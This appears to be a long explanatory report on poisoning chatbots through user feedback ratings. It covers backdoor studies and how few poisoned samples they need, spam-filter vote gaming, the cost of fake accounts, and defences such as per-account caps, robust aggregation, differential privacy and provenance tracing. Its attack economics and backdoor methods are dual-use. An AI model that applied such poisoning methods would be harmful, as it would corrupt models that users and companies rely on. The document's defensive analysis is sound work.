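Hillel and colleagues found that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of bad records, and much less on the number of clean ones. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) had reached the same conclusion about other kinds of training data in a larger study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Here, the trigger was a phrase that made the model produce gibberish.

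The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 bad documents, but failed in all of them with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest models' training data and 0.00016% of the largest models'.

Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 bad examples were enough to make the trigger work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

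Hillel and colleagues suggest that a small number of false ratings can change a model because few honest ratings oppose them, though they didn't test this explanation directly. The training program works through the records a few at a time, and each one adjusts the parameters slightly. A false rating about share prices makes a false claim about share prices more likely. Thousands of honest ratings of recipes and poems adjust the model in other ways, and hardly any of them oppose that claim. In an opinion poll, by contrast, honest replies dilute false ones, so a hundred false replies make up 5% of a poll of 2,000 people but only 1% of a poll of 10,000.

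If an attack takes a fixed number of ratings, growth doesn't protect a service from it. Suppose a chatbot's training data grows from one million ratings to ten million. An attacker who had to supply 0.1% of the ratings would then need 10,000 instead of 1,000, but one who needs 100 at either size would have no extra work to do. Growth also brings in more users, some of whom may want to attack the model.

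Souly and colleagues' results apply only partly to ratings. Their attacker wrote the bad examples in full, which a chatbot user can't do. The number of bad examples needed also depends on the company's choices. It fell from 90 to 20 when Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the model. Later training can also undo the damage. About 100 examples of correct behaviour brought the success rate of the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30%, though a company would have to know or guess which behaviour needed correcting.

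Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must act first and the company can then inspect both the data and the trained model. Anthropic also argues that attackers find it harder to get a particular document into the training data than to produce enough bad documents. This second argument is less reassuring for chatbots trained on feedback, because the company asks every user to contribute data, while a stranger's web page may never reach a training set.

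### Later experiments

Researchers had tested several parts of this finding by the end of 2026, mostly on small models. The number of bad examples needed seems to vary with what the attacker wants. *SilentCall* (2026) describes attempts to plant a hidden action in an AI agent, using 161 training runs on a model with four billion parameters. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 bad examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The number of clean examples again made little difference. So "near-constant" means that the number needed for a given attack stays about the same as the dataset grows, and some attacks need more than 250.

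Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, also planted a harmful action in agents. When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, a model with four billion parameters performed the action at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of test prompts. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the figure was 1.4%. The total amount of text stayed the same, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the text, but it suggests that complicated behaviour takes far more than 250 documents. The backdoor also survived ordinary clean training afterwards, and larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones.

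Their largest model was still tiny compared with those behind the leading chatbots. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly notes that Souly and colleagues' experiment doesn't prove that 250 documents could plant a complex policy, such as one for stealing data, in a leading model.

Adding clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the same model that had been told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every prompt included the name Michael. The model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 clean lists requested by other users, the model gave German answers to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and to none of those that didn't.

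Clarke and colleagues think the clean lists provided a contrast. Training on Michael's lists alone could not separate the effect of his name from the effect of being asked for numbers. When the data also included other users' lists, which lacked the German influence, his name became the distinguishing feature. Unrelated clean data weakened the effect, and too few bad examples produced no effect, however many clean ones the researchers added.

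Nobody seems to have tested whether thumbs-up ratings that do no harm on their own can cause harm when mixed with other users' ratings. If they can, a company couldn't clear a suspicious batch by training a model on that batch alone and finding nothing wrong.

General damage follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of a model's training text at random and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The damage depended on the share of bad data, approximately as

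damage = C × (share of bad data)^a

where C and a vary with the model and the length of training. If something similar holds for ratings, carelessness and deliberate attacks call for different calculations. Halving the share of careless ratings would reduce the damage they do, whereas halving the number of coordinated false ratings might not help at all.

### How many people would a rule have to stop?

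Suppose that 100 bad ratings are enough to plant a false claim, and that 1,000 people would each give one. If a rule deters half of them, 500 bad ratings remain. That is still five times as many as are needed, so the rule may prevent none of the harm. To bring the number below 100, the rule would have to deter more than 90% of these people.

In general, if k bad ratings are enough and n people would each give one, the rule must stop a share greater than

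1 − k/n

| People willing to give one bad rating | Left if the rule stops half | Share the rule must stop (k = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 75 | More than 33% |
| 1,000 | 500 | More than 90% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | More than 99% |

A modestly effective rule can therefore stop a small campaign but not a large one. The available evidence doesn't suggest that rules are close to 90% effective. Even the direct request to crowd workers prevented only about a quarter of the cheating.

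A rule against bad ratings would protect a model more easily if an attack's success depended on their share of all ratings rather than their number. If an attack needed 0.1% of all ratings and bad ones made up 0.15%, a rule that stopped half of the bad ones would bring the share below the threshold. It would still do so if the service and the number of bad ratings both grew tenfold. When an attack needs a fixed number of bad ratings, the same growth means the rule must stop a larger share of people every year.

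These 1,000 people also have to want the same thing. If 1,000 pranksters each promote a different falsehood, each falsehood gets only one rating, which is probably harmless. Ratings add up only if someone organises the raters, as in a public campaign, or if the raters share a motive, like the taxpayers who mark down unwelcome answers.

If one person gives all 100 ratings, a prohibition doesn't protect the model when that person ignores it, even if the other 999,999 users out of a million obey. That person is also unlikely to be an average user, since someone who plans 100 false ratings has a reason for giving them. With sixty accounts, the sleep-remedy seller would need fewer than two ratings from each on average.

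Even a rule that deters most people can fail if a few people could each carry out the attack alone. Suppose there are ten such people, and the rule has a 90% chance of deterring each of them independently. The chance that it deters all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the chance for each person is 50%, the chance that it deters all ten is about one in a thousand.

A sharp threshold of 100 is a simplification. Success rose more gradually in some of the experiments, so cutting 1,000 bad ratings to 500 might weaken the effect a little. The threshold was sharper in others, such as *SilentCall*, where the number of bad examples determined whether the model learned the backdoor but not how strong the backdoor was.

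Filtering also has to bring the number of bad ratings below the threshold, since a filter that catches half of 1,000 still leaves 500. But bad ratings must support the same claim to work, so a company that finds the claim can remove all of them together, whereas each person must be persuaded separately to follow a rule. Limiting each account's influence helps against one person with 100 ratings but does little about 1,000 people with one each.

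### Would these ratings break the terms?

Hillel and colleagues warn of "malicious but protocol-compliant user feedback". They appear to mean that the attacker uses the product as designed, typing prompts and clicking ratings, without breaking into anything. They don't discuss the separate question of whether the attacker also complies with the terms of service.

One person can type a few hundred prompts by hand from a single account, without bots or fake accounts. At a minute each, 200 ratings would take less than three and a half hours. That person would not break the clauses that are easiest to enforce, so the provider would have to rely on its general bans on interfering with or manipulating the service.

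The bans on adversarial prompting at Google and SpaceXSI fit this attacker better than the sleep-remedy seller, because this attack needs an odd prompt, while the seller asks ordinary questions about insomnia. But a teacher writing a true-or-false quiz might also ask a chatbot for a false statement, and someone who trains programmers might ask for insecure code as an example of what to avoid. So the prompt alone doesn't establish a breach, and neither does a thumbs-up for an answer that did what the user asked.

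The company would have a much better case if it looked at the whole account. A teacher has no obvious reason to make nearly the same request 100 times and approve only the answers that contain the false statement. That pattern is good evidence of an attempt to manipulate the model, and most companies could probably ban the account under their existing terms. When 1,000 people each contribute one rating, no single account shows the pattern. The company might be able to prove that a campaign took place but not that any particular person joined it.

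A clause that prohibits users from approving answers they know to be false would settle some of this. It would clearly cover Hillel and colleagues' attacker, but it might not cover the seller, who may believe his remedy works.

Hillel and colleagues ran their experiments on downloaded models and contacted the major AI providers about the results. For now, only the companies can safely find out how many ratings it would take to change their own models.

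## Gmail's spam reports: limiting the influence of each account

In experiments, a few hundred ratings were enough to change a small model, and a rule is unlikely to stop everyone who might submit them. A company can also limit how much any one account can change the model, regardless of the user's intent. Email providers have needed such limits for years because their spam filters learn partly from users' reports, and spammers can open accounts and file reports too.

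### Spammers who vote for their own spam

When a Gmail user marks a message in the spam folder as "not spam", Google can treat the report as a sign that its filter made a mistake. A spammer who controls Gmail accounts can therefore send messages to them and report each one as "not spam". If Google trains on those reports, the next filter may let more of the spammer's messages through to other users.

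In *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview of abuse he had seen at Google, Bursztein (2018) wrote that some of the most advanced spammers regularly tried this, making at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. He gave no figures for how far any attempt shifted the filter, so the case is better evidence that people attack feedback systems than that the attacks succeed.

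An extra rule would hardly have deterred these people, who were already breaking Google's rules by sending spam. Microsoft had tried a stronger measure against the spammer Boris Mizhen, suing him in 2003 for spamming users of Hotmail, its email service. He settled, agreeing to pay $2 million and leave Hotmail users alone. Virus Bulletin (2010) reported that Microsoft sued him again in 2010, accusing him of gaming its filter with "not spam" reports from phony accounts. If Microsoft was right, he wasn't deterred by the payment or by his agreement with a company that knew who he was.

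Some spammers use hijacked accounts instead of opening their own. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) described a "vote gaming attack", in which bots used large numbers of hijacked webmail accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam.

Bursztein adds that the person who benefits from fake feedback isn't always responsible for it. He had seen attackers promote innocent people's content to cover their own tracks or to get those people punished. A rival of the sleep-remedy seller could give his brand clumsy fake thumbs-ups and wait for the chatbot company to blacklist it. Discounting suspicious ratings is therefore safer than punishing whoever gains from them.

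### How 1% of the messages ruined a spam filter

Researchers knew well before the Gmail attacks that a small amount of bad data could do a lot of damage. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They wrote emails containing tens of thousands of ordinary words and had the filter learn from them as examples of spam. The filter began to treat those words as signs of spam and block legitimate mail. With 101 such emails in a training set of about 10,000, it made so many mistakes that it would have been useless to most users.

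The 1% figure understates the attack because each attack email was very long. When attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained over six times as many words as all the others combined. A limit on the number of messages per sender would not have prevented most of this extra text. Limits on chatbot ratings could fail in the same way if the company counts a single thumbs-up on a long chat as approval of a hundred answers.

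### Google's three defences

Bursztein recommends three defences against this kind of poisoning. The first is to stop a small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large share of the training data. A company can cap the number of examples it takes from each user, or give each additional example from the same user less weight.

Suppose the sleep-remedy seller gives 100 thumbs-ups from each of his sixty accounts, for a total of 6,000. A cap of five per account leaves 300. If each rating instead counts half as much as the one before, an account's total weight (1 + ½ + ¼ + ...) stays below two, so all sixty accounts together count for less than 120 ratings. Either method removes at least 95% of his influence, but what remains could still be enough, since 100 bad records worked in some of Hillel and colleagues' experiments. A cap of one rating per account would leave him with 60,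 which is below that number.

Unlike the filtering by user that Ju and colleagues tested for BlenderBot, a cap doesn't require the company to work out who is lying. It limits the seller's influence even if all his ratings look honest. But it also discards most of the ratings from someone who carefully rates 500 answers a year, which is a loss if careful raters are scarce.

The second defence is to compare the new model with the old one before release. In what Bursztein calls a dark launch, both models process the same live traffic, and engineers look at where their outputs differ. Unlike OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o, this can reveal that a model has become more flattering even if all users like the change.

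A random sample of traffic may still miss a narrow change. If one prompt in 10,000 is about insomnia, a sample of 100,000 prompts contains about ten of them. An attack that raises mentions of the remedy from 1% of the answers to them to 20% would add about two mentions to the sample. In a sample of 1,000 insomnia prompts, the same attack would raise mentions from about 10 to about 200, which would be hard to overlook. So the company should take extra samples on the subjects that received the new ratings, especially where a few accounts supplied many of them.

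Bursztein's third defence is a "golden dataset", a fixed set of examples with trusted answers that every new model must handle correctly before release. Only this defence could clearly catch the effect of taxpayers who mark down bad news. Each of them may have given just one rating, so a cap wouldn't help. Comparing models would show an increase in answers saying "you owe nothing", but not whether those answers were wrong. Testing the new model on a few hundred tax questions with answers checked by an accountant would show whether it was getting them wrong.

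Nelson and colleagues used trusted examples to test individual messages. They repeatedly trained the filter on a small sample of mail, with and without the message being tested, and counted how many more mistakes the message caused on 50 others. The test caught all the dictionary-style emails and flagged none of the 120 ordinary spam messages they tried. But it failed against a narrower attack, in which a dishonest contractor sends spam full of a competitor's name so that the filter will later block the competitor's bid. The 50 messages included no such bid, so the attack emails caused few extra mistakes on them.

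A trusted test set for a chatbot has the same gap, since a company is unlikely to write a test for a particular sleep remedy. The company could ask the chatbot for recommendations in several hundred product categories and investigate any brand whose share of the recommendations has jumped.

### Averages that resist false ratings

A company can also change how it combines the ratings that pass these checks. Suppose nine people honestly rate an answer from 0 to 10, and their scores are 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The mean is 4, and so are the median (the middle score) and a trimmed mean that drops the two lowest and two highest scores before averaging the rest. An attacker then adds some scores of 10.

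| False tens added | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5 |
| 8 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 6 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 10 |

The mean is not robust to any false ratings, because on a scale with no maximum a single one could move it as far as the attacker liked. The trimmed mean works as long as there are no more false ratings than the number it drops from each end, which here is two out of eleven, or about 18%. Beyond that, it can do worse than the ordinary mean because it also discards honest low scores. The median works as long as fewer than half the ratings are false. With eight false ratings among seventeen, it is still a score that an honest person gave, but with ten among nineteen it becomes the attacker's number.

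These methods work poorly for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With only two possible ratings, the median is a majority vote, so an answer that 51% of people like gets the same score as one that 99% like. Most answers also get at most one rating, so there is nothing to average. Engineers can instead calculate how each user's data would change the model's parameters, then take the median or trimmed mean of those changes for each parameter.

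Someone who knows how the company combines ratings can still exaggerate their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single dishonest rater can make the result of one existing training method almost arbitrarily worse. In the paper's example, the rater pretends to care strongly about a feature of the answers that doesn't matter to anyone, which gives the rater much more influence over the features that do.

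They also proved that complete protection can greatly reduce raters' total satisfaction with the model. A method is strategyproof if no rater can ever get a model he prefers by lying. According to a classic theorem about voting, any such method must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. Kleine Buening and colleagues deduce that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method can give k raters only 1/k of the total satisfaction that the best possible model would, which is 1% for 100 raters.

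Their alternative estimates a separate reward model for each rater, then takes the median of each parameter, with some allowance for uncertainty. Under certain assumptions, raters gain almost nothing by lying, but the method needs many varied ratings from each of them. A company could use it with a few dozen paid judges. Most chatbot users give far too few ratings to estimate a reward model from those alone, and a cap of five would make that even harder.

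### Testing poisoning at a realistic scale

The best test of limits on ordinary users' contributions comes from federated learning. In this method, each user's phone adjusts a copy of the model using data on the phone, and the company's server combines the adjustments without seeing the data. Google has used federated learning to improve word suggestions in Gboard, its phone keyboard.

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argued that earlier research had exaggerated the danger. Some well-known attacks assumed that the attacker controlled 25% of participating devices, which for Gboard would mean 250 million phones. The researchers, two of whom worked at Google, considered 0.1% a realistic maximum for an attacker who can only feed phones bad data, and 0.01% for one who breaks into phones and sends false adjustments directly.

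At those levels, bad data did little harm even when the server simply averaged the adjustments. In the paper's summary of the results, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.4% on handwritten characters, from 86.6% to 85.1% on small photographs, and from 85.4% to 85.3% on shopping records. A later passage gives the loss on handwritten characters as closer to five points. False adjustments sent directly did more harm, cutting accuracy on handwritten characters to 73.4%.

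Robust aggregation removed most of the remaining damage. Even when the attacker controlled 1% of the devices, accuracy usually fell by less than one point. Norm-bounding, which takes little compute, did about as well as much more elaborate methods. The server measures the overall size of each adjustment and shrinks any that exceed a limit. If the limit is 3 and an adjustment has size 12, the server multiplies it by a quarter.

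Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that a cap on each device's data is a "highly effective (yet simple)" defence. In the first tests, each bad device held at least 20,000 false examples, while an ordinary one held a few dozen. Even a loose cap of 100 times the ordinary amount reduced the attack's harm to negligible levels in models trained with robust aggregation.

These results are less reassuring for a chatbot company than they look, because the attackers were trying to make the model worse at everything. The sleep-remedy seller wants to change answers on only one subject, which would hardly affect overall accuracy. If such an attack needs a fixed number of bad ratings, its success depends little on the percentage of users who take part. The researchers also assume the company already keeps fake accounts out. They estimate that each phone an attacker controls would cost about $25, whereas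 the seller only needs more accounts.

Shejwalkar and colleagues are among the few researchers on poisoning who treat contracts as some protection. They think direct tampering is unlikely when the participants are banks or hospitals, partly because these organisations are bound by contract and have professionally maintained systems. Anyone who tampered would risk being in breach of contract or criminally liable. But they are describing at most about a hundred identified organisations, each with a great deal to lose.

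### A mathematical limit on each user's influence

Differential privacy guarantees that the outcome of training depends very little on any one person's data. Its inventors wanted to protect privacy, but the guarantee also makes a model hard for any one person to poison. To apply it to users, the company caps the size of each user's adjustment to the model, adds the adjustments together, and adds random noise to obscure the effect of any one user.

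A number called epsilon (ε) measures how strict the guarantee is, with smaller values being stricter. In its simplest form, replacing one user's data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718. Replacing a second user's data can multiply it by e^ε again, so k users acting together can multiply it by at most

e^(kε)

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) used this step-by-step argument to prove a limit on poisoning by k records. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) extended it to k users. The table assumes that ε is 0.1 and that, without poisoning, the model would have a 1% chance of recommending the seller's remedy.

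| Dishonest accounts (k) | Largest possible increase | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 46 | 99 times | 99% |
| 60 | 403 times | No limit |
| 100 | 22,026 times | No limit |

Ten accounts can have only a little influence, but from 47 onwards the guarantee offers no protection, because the maximum probability it allows is above 100%. It covers more accounts when the outcome starts out less likely. If the chance is one in a million, 100 accounts can raise it to no more than 2.2%. The seller's chance starts out higher because the chatbot already mentions his brand occasionally. The guarantee also applies per account rather than per person, so he can escape it with his sixty accounts.

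Many practical methods offer a slightly weaker guarantee, which allows a small extra probability, δ (delta). This extra probability also grows with the number of accounts. If δ is one in a million for one account and ε is still 0.1, the extra probability is about 16 in a million for ten accounts but as much as 21 percentage points for a hundred.

An empty guarantee doesn't mean that an attack will succeed. When Ma and colleagues attacked differentially private models, they needed more bad data than the theory required. But the noise makes the model less accurate, and this can cancel out the benefit. Xie and colleagues, working with small models that classified images and tweets, calculated how many dishonest users could take part without changing a model's answer. If δ is negligible, the answer is safe against any number below

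K = ln(A/B) / (2ε)

where A is the model's confidence in its preferred answer and B is its confidence in the runner-up. With confidences of 80% and 20% and an ε of 0.1, K is 6.9, so the answer survives six dishonest users. Suppose the company halves ε to 0.05, and the extra noise brings the confidences to 55% and 45%. K falls to about 2.0, even though the privacy guarantee is now stricter. Xie and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments, where moderate noise gave more protection than either very little or a great deal.

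### Attackers who watch the model change

All these calculations are for an attacker who supplies bad data only once. But a chatbot user can try each new model after its release and adjust his ratings. If the remedy now appears in answers about insomnia but not about jet lag, the seller can rate answers about jet lag next.

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, developed a way to calculate the most harm such a person could do. They consider a model that updates itself after every example. At each step there is a fixed chance that the example comes from an attacker who knows the model's exact current state. In the simplest case, the model is only estimating an average:

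new estimate = (1 − η) × old estimate + η × new rating

Here η (eta) sets how far each rating moves the estimate. When honest ratings happen to push the estimate too high or too low, the attacker pushes it further in the same direction. He couldn't do this if he had to choose all his ratings in advance.

Bose and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the attacker's average long-run effect, then looked for training settings that kept both this limit and ordinary error low. They tested image classifiers with 1% to 5% bad data, and none of the attacks they tried exceeded the limit. They also calculated limits for a simple reward model trained on ratings of chatbot answers, and found that badly chosen settings could leave it vulnerable to an adaptive attacker. A company can therefore make a model harder to poison by choosing how fast it learns. So far these guarantees cover only simple linear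 models, and the researchers leave the models used in modern chatbots to future work.

### Training that expects some ratings to be wrong

Several newer methods build the possibility of wrong ratings into preference tuning. The simplest assumes that each recorded preference has the same chance, q, of being the wrong way round. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the correction:

corrected loss = ((1 − q) × L − q × L′) / (1 − 2q)

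L is the model's usual penalty for disagreeing with the recorded preference, and L′ is the penalty it would get if that preference were reversed. Over many ratings, the subtraction cancels the average effect of the wrong ones. When q reaches one half, the formula divides by zero, because ratings that are wrong half the time contain no information.

This correction works for careless ratings but not for a campaign of false ones. If 1,000 of a million ratings are false, q is only 0.1% and the correction changes almost nothing. But if 900 of those false ratings concern insomnia, and honest users supplied only 100 ratings on that subject, 90% of the ratings about insomnia are wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes a method that estimates a separate chance of error for each comparison, which should help with questions that many people find confusing. However, it learns those chances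 from the same ratings, so it probably has the same weakness as Ju and colleagues' filters on subjects where most of the ratings are false.

Random mistakes seem fairly harmless. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested this by reversing a random share of the preferences used to train two reward models. It took reversing 16% of the preferences for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one to halve the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. The models' accuracy, which developers usually check, didn't track this loss, so a company that looked only at accuracy could miss a good deal of corruption.

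The newest of these methods, from October 2026, deals with deliberate attacks. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* observes that reversing a preference changes a simple model more when the two answers are very different. A company can therefore calculate in advance which reversals would do the most damage. The method removes the K most influential comparisons, whether or not they are honest, and a gentler version gives them less weight instead.

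The researchers tested it on 160,000 comparisons after reversing 30% of them. When they reversed the most influential ones, removal cut the model's distance from one trained on clean data by almost 90%, from 0.155 to 0.018 on their scale. Against an attack designed to steer the model towards a chosen target, removal improved on a comparable undefended method by only 9%.

The company also has to guess K. If K is smaller than the number of reversed comparisons, the guarantee no longer holds, and if K is too large, the company throws away good data. At low levels of attack, the defence could do more harm than the attack. This matters because a chatbot company would probably face a much smaller share of false ratings than 30%, which is meant as a severe test.

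### The price of 100 ratings

Caps, medians and differential privacy all limit the influence of each account, so they are only as strong as the company's control over who can open accounts. If the company accepts at most c ratings from each account, an attacker who needs R ratings needs R/c accounts, rounded up. For example, with a cap of five, an attacker needs 20 accounts to submit 100 ratings.

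Fake accounts can be cheap. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced an index of prices for fake account verifications on more than 500 sites. *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a 'thriving underground market', study finds* (Min, 2025) reported prices as low as 8 cents. Over the year to July 2025, the average price was 26 cents in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers need photo ID.

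| Cap per account | Accounts for 100 ratings | Cost at $0.08 | Cost at $0.26 | Cost at $4.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | $0.40 | $1.30 | $24.65 |
| 5 | 20 | $1.60 | $5.20 | $98.60 |
| 1 | 100 | $8.00 | $26.00 | $493.00 |

Chatbot accounts may cost more than this, and an attacker also has to make them look like real people's accounts. But at American prices even the strictest cap adds only $26 to the cost of an attack, which would hardly matter to a seller who expects to make a few sales. Requiring a Japanese-style identity check raises the cost more than reducing the cap from 20 to five.

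Caps may even encourage the trade in fake accounts. Bursztein attributes much of the growth in black markets for accounts and addresses to widespread limits on how often each one can use a service.

A cap on ratings per account also limits an attacker more if the company applies it before selecting conversations for training. Suppose the company trains on one in fifty rated conversations. If it selects conversations first and then applies a cap of five per account, an attacker with 20 accounts that each submit 250 ratings will get about 100 ratings into the training data. If it applies the cap first, only five ratings from each account are eligible for selection, and the attacker needs about 1,000 accounts to get the same number in. At 26 cents per account, this raises the attacker's cost from $5.20 to $260.

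The company could raise the price further by counting only ratings from accounts that are several months old or belong to paying subscribers. At $20 a month, 20 subscriptions cost $400 a month. But counting only subscribers' ratings would exclude feedback from free users, who may want different things from a chatbot. A clause limiting each person to one account would also raise the price if the company could find duplicates.

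### Rare subjects and small groups

A median can tolerate nearly half of its ratings being false, but this only helps if honest users supply most of the ratings on the subject the attacker targets. On a service with a million ratings, 300 false ones make up 0.03%. But if all 300 concern herbal sleep remedies, and honest users have supplied only 40 ratings on that subject, then 88% of the ratings on it are false and the attacker controls the median.

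A company could let users' ratings influence its answers on a subject only when several hundred established accounts have rated answers about it, and rely on paid judges otherwise. This would leave rare subjects with less feedback, but the feedback there is the easiest to fake. The minimum wouldn't help with the taxpayers, who could be an honest majority on a common subject. Using the median rating wouldn't help either, because it would reflect the majority's ratings.

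Methods that ignore unusual ratings can also ignore people with unusual needs. Suppose 100 people rate an answer laid out as a table. Of these, 97 can see the table and give it 8 out of 10, while three use screen-reading software that garbles it and give it 1. The median is 8, and so is a trimmed mean that drops five scores from each end, because it discards all three complaints. The ordinary mean is 7.8, which isn't much better as a summary, but the complaints remain in the data, where a reward model might learn that people who mention a screen reader dislike tables. Differential privacy limits the influence of these three users just as it would limit the influence of three attackers.

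One possible remedy is to train the model to benefit whichever group it serves worst. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that an existing method of this kind isn't strategyproof either, since a rater may gain by misrepresenting what he wants. The seller could exploit such a system by having his accounts pose as long-term insomniacs whom ordinary advice hasn't helped.

The company may not be able to tell a neglected group from a coordinated one by ratings alone, because in both cases a small number of people disagree with everyone else in the same way. It could have staff read a sample of the conversations behind the ratings that its methods discard. Complaints about garbled tables would probably make sense to them, but they would find it odd that sixty insomniacs all praised the same obscure brand.

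## Tracing bad training data to its source

Limits on each account reduce the damage one person can do, but some bad data will still get through. The company may find out only after release, for example when its new model starts recommending a herbal remedy to every user who mentions trouble sleeping. It then needs to find out which records caused this, who supplied them and which other models were trained on them. How quickly it can do so depends mostly on what it recorded when it collected the chats.

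### What to record about each chat

For one rated chat, a provenance record might look like this.

| Field | Example | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Account | A code that stands for one user | Finding everything else that user supplied |
| Time | 3 March, 21:14 | Spotting bursts of similar ratings |
| Product | Free plan, phone app | Narrowing a fault to one product |
| Consent | Training allowed, under the January terms | Showing that the company may use the chat |
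| Model version | The version that wrote the answer | Separating old faults from new ones |
| Filters passed | Spam filter 6, safety filter 11 | Finding what else a faulty filter let through |
| Training runs | Reward model 14, chat model 9 | Knowing which models to withdraw or retrain |

Engineers could probably reconstruct most of these fields from server logs, but not the last one. Without it, the company can keep a banned account's chats out of its next model but can't tell which existing models were trained on them.

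Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins for no good reason. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, a personality setting called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. OpenAI could make that comparison only because it knew which setting had produced each answer. The fault came from a reward signal used to train that personality, which had favoured answers that mentioned such creatures, and not from any wrongdoing by users.

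By then the habit had spread to other settings. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* quotes OpenAI's explanation that this can happen when a company reuses a model's answers as training data. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered its data, but it admits in *Where the goblins came from* that GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI employees soon noticed the same habit in GPT-5.5.

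### From one bad answer to sixty accounts

Suppose a chatbot company compares its new model with the old one and finds that the new one mentions the sleep-remedy seller's brand much more often. Engineers search the training records for the brand name and find 6,400 answers that contain it, approved by 430 accounts. Sixty of those accounts gave 100 approvals each, while the other 370 gave 400 in total. The sixty accounts were all opened within the same nine days.

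This is still only a suspicious pattern, so the engineers test it by retraining the reward model without the 6,000 ratings, and its preference for the remedy disappears. They then check the sixty accounts' other records and find 900 ratings of answers about jet lag and stress, which the text search missed because the answers never name the brand. The engineers exclude all 6,900 records from future training. The list of training runs shows that a smaller model was trained on the same batch, so the company rolls both models back to their previous versions, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and retrains them.

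Excluding whole accounts matters because a search that found 97% of the 6,000 ratings would still miss 180. Some of Hillel and colleagues' attacks needed fewer than that.

The search was easy because the engineers had a brand name to look for. If a model has started writing insecure code, there may be no similar word to search for.

### Poison Forensics

In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) presented a method that needs no search term. It starts from a single wrong answer and eliminates training data that did not contribute to it, until only the records responsible are left. They tested it on classifiers, models that sort images or computer files into categories.

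1. For each training record, calculate how the model's last layer would change if the model became completely undecided about that record. Records that taught the model similar things get similar results.
2. Divide the records into two groups by these results.
3. Make a copy of the model forget one group, by training it to be undecided about those records while still getting the others right.
4. Give the copy the input that caused the wrong answer. If it is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, that group was innocent, so set it aside.
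5. Divide the remaining records again, and repeat until no more can be set aside.

The idea is that poisoned data trains a model to do something that clean data doesn't, so making the model forget clean data shouldn't weaken that behavior. In one test, the attackers had put a yellow square on some training images so that the model would mislabel any picture with the square. The average scores that Shan and colleagues report correspond to the model giving the wrong label a probability of about 91%. That probability rose to 98% after the model forgot a clean group of training data and fell to 0.1% after it forgot a poisoned group.

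They tested the method on nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 wrong answers for each. Precision, the share of flagged records that were poisoned, was at least 98.4%. Recall, the share of poisoned records that the method found, was at least 96.8%. The yellow-square test had 50,000 images, 5,000 of them poisoned, so its results mean the method found about 4,945 of these and wrongly flagged about 25 others. The slowest case, with 2.6 million photographs of faces, took three and a half hours on one graphics card.

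Most of the poisoned records that the method missed seem to have had little effect. In an attack that used real eyeglasses as the trigger, removing the missed records reduced the attack's success rate by only 0.08 points, compared with 1.02 for the same number of poisoned records chosen at random. Disguising the poisoned records didn't help attackers much either. In one series of tests, attackers made them look progressively more like clean data. By the time the method's precision had fallen from 99.5% to 95.9%, the attack's success rate had fallen from 99.5% to 28.3%.

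These are very good results, but several of the attacks poisoned 10% of the training data, far more than one person is likely to supply to a chatbot. The method also assumes that somebody has noticed a wrong answer and that at most half the data is bad. A wrong answer is harder to define for a chatbot because it writes free text, although engineers could perhaps measure the probability that the model names the remedy.

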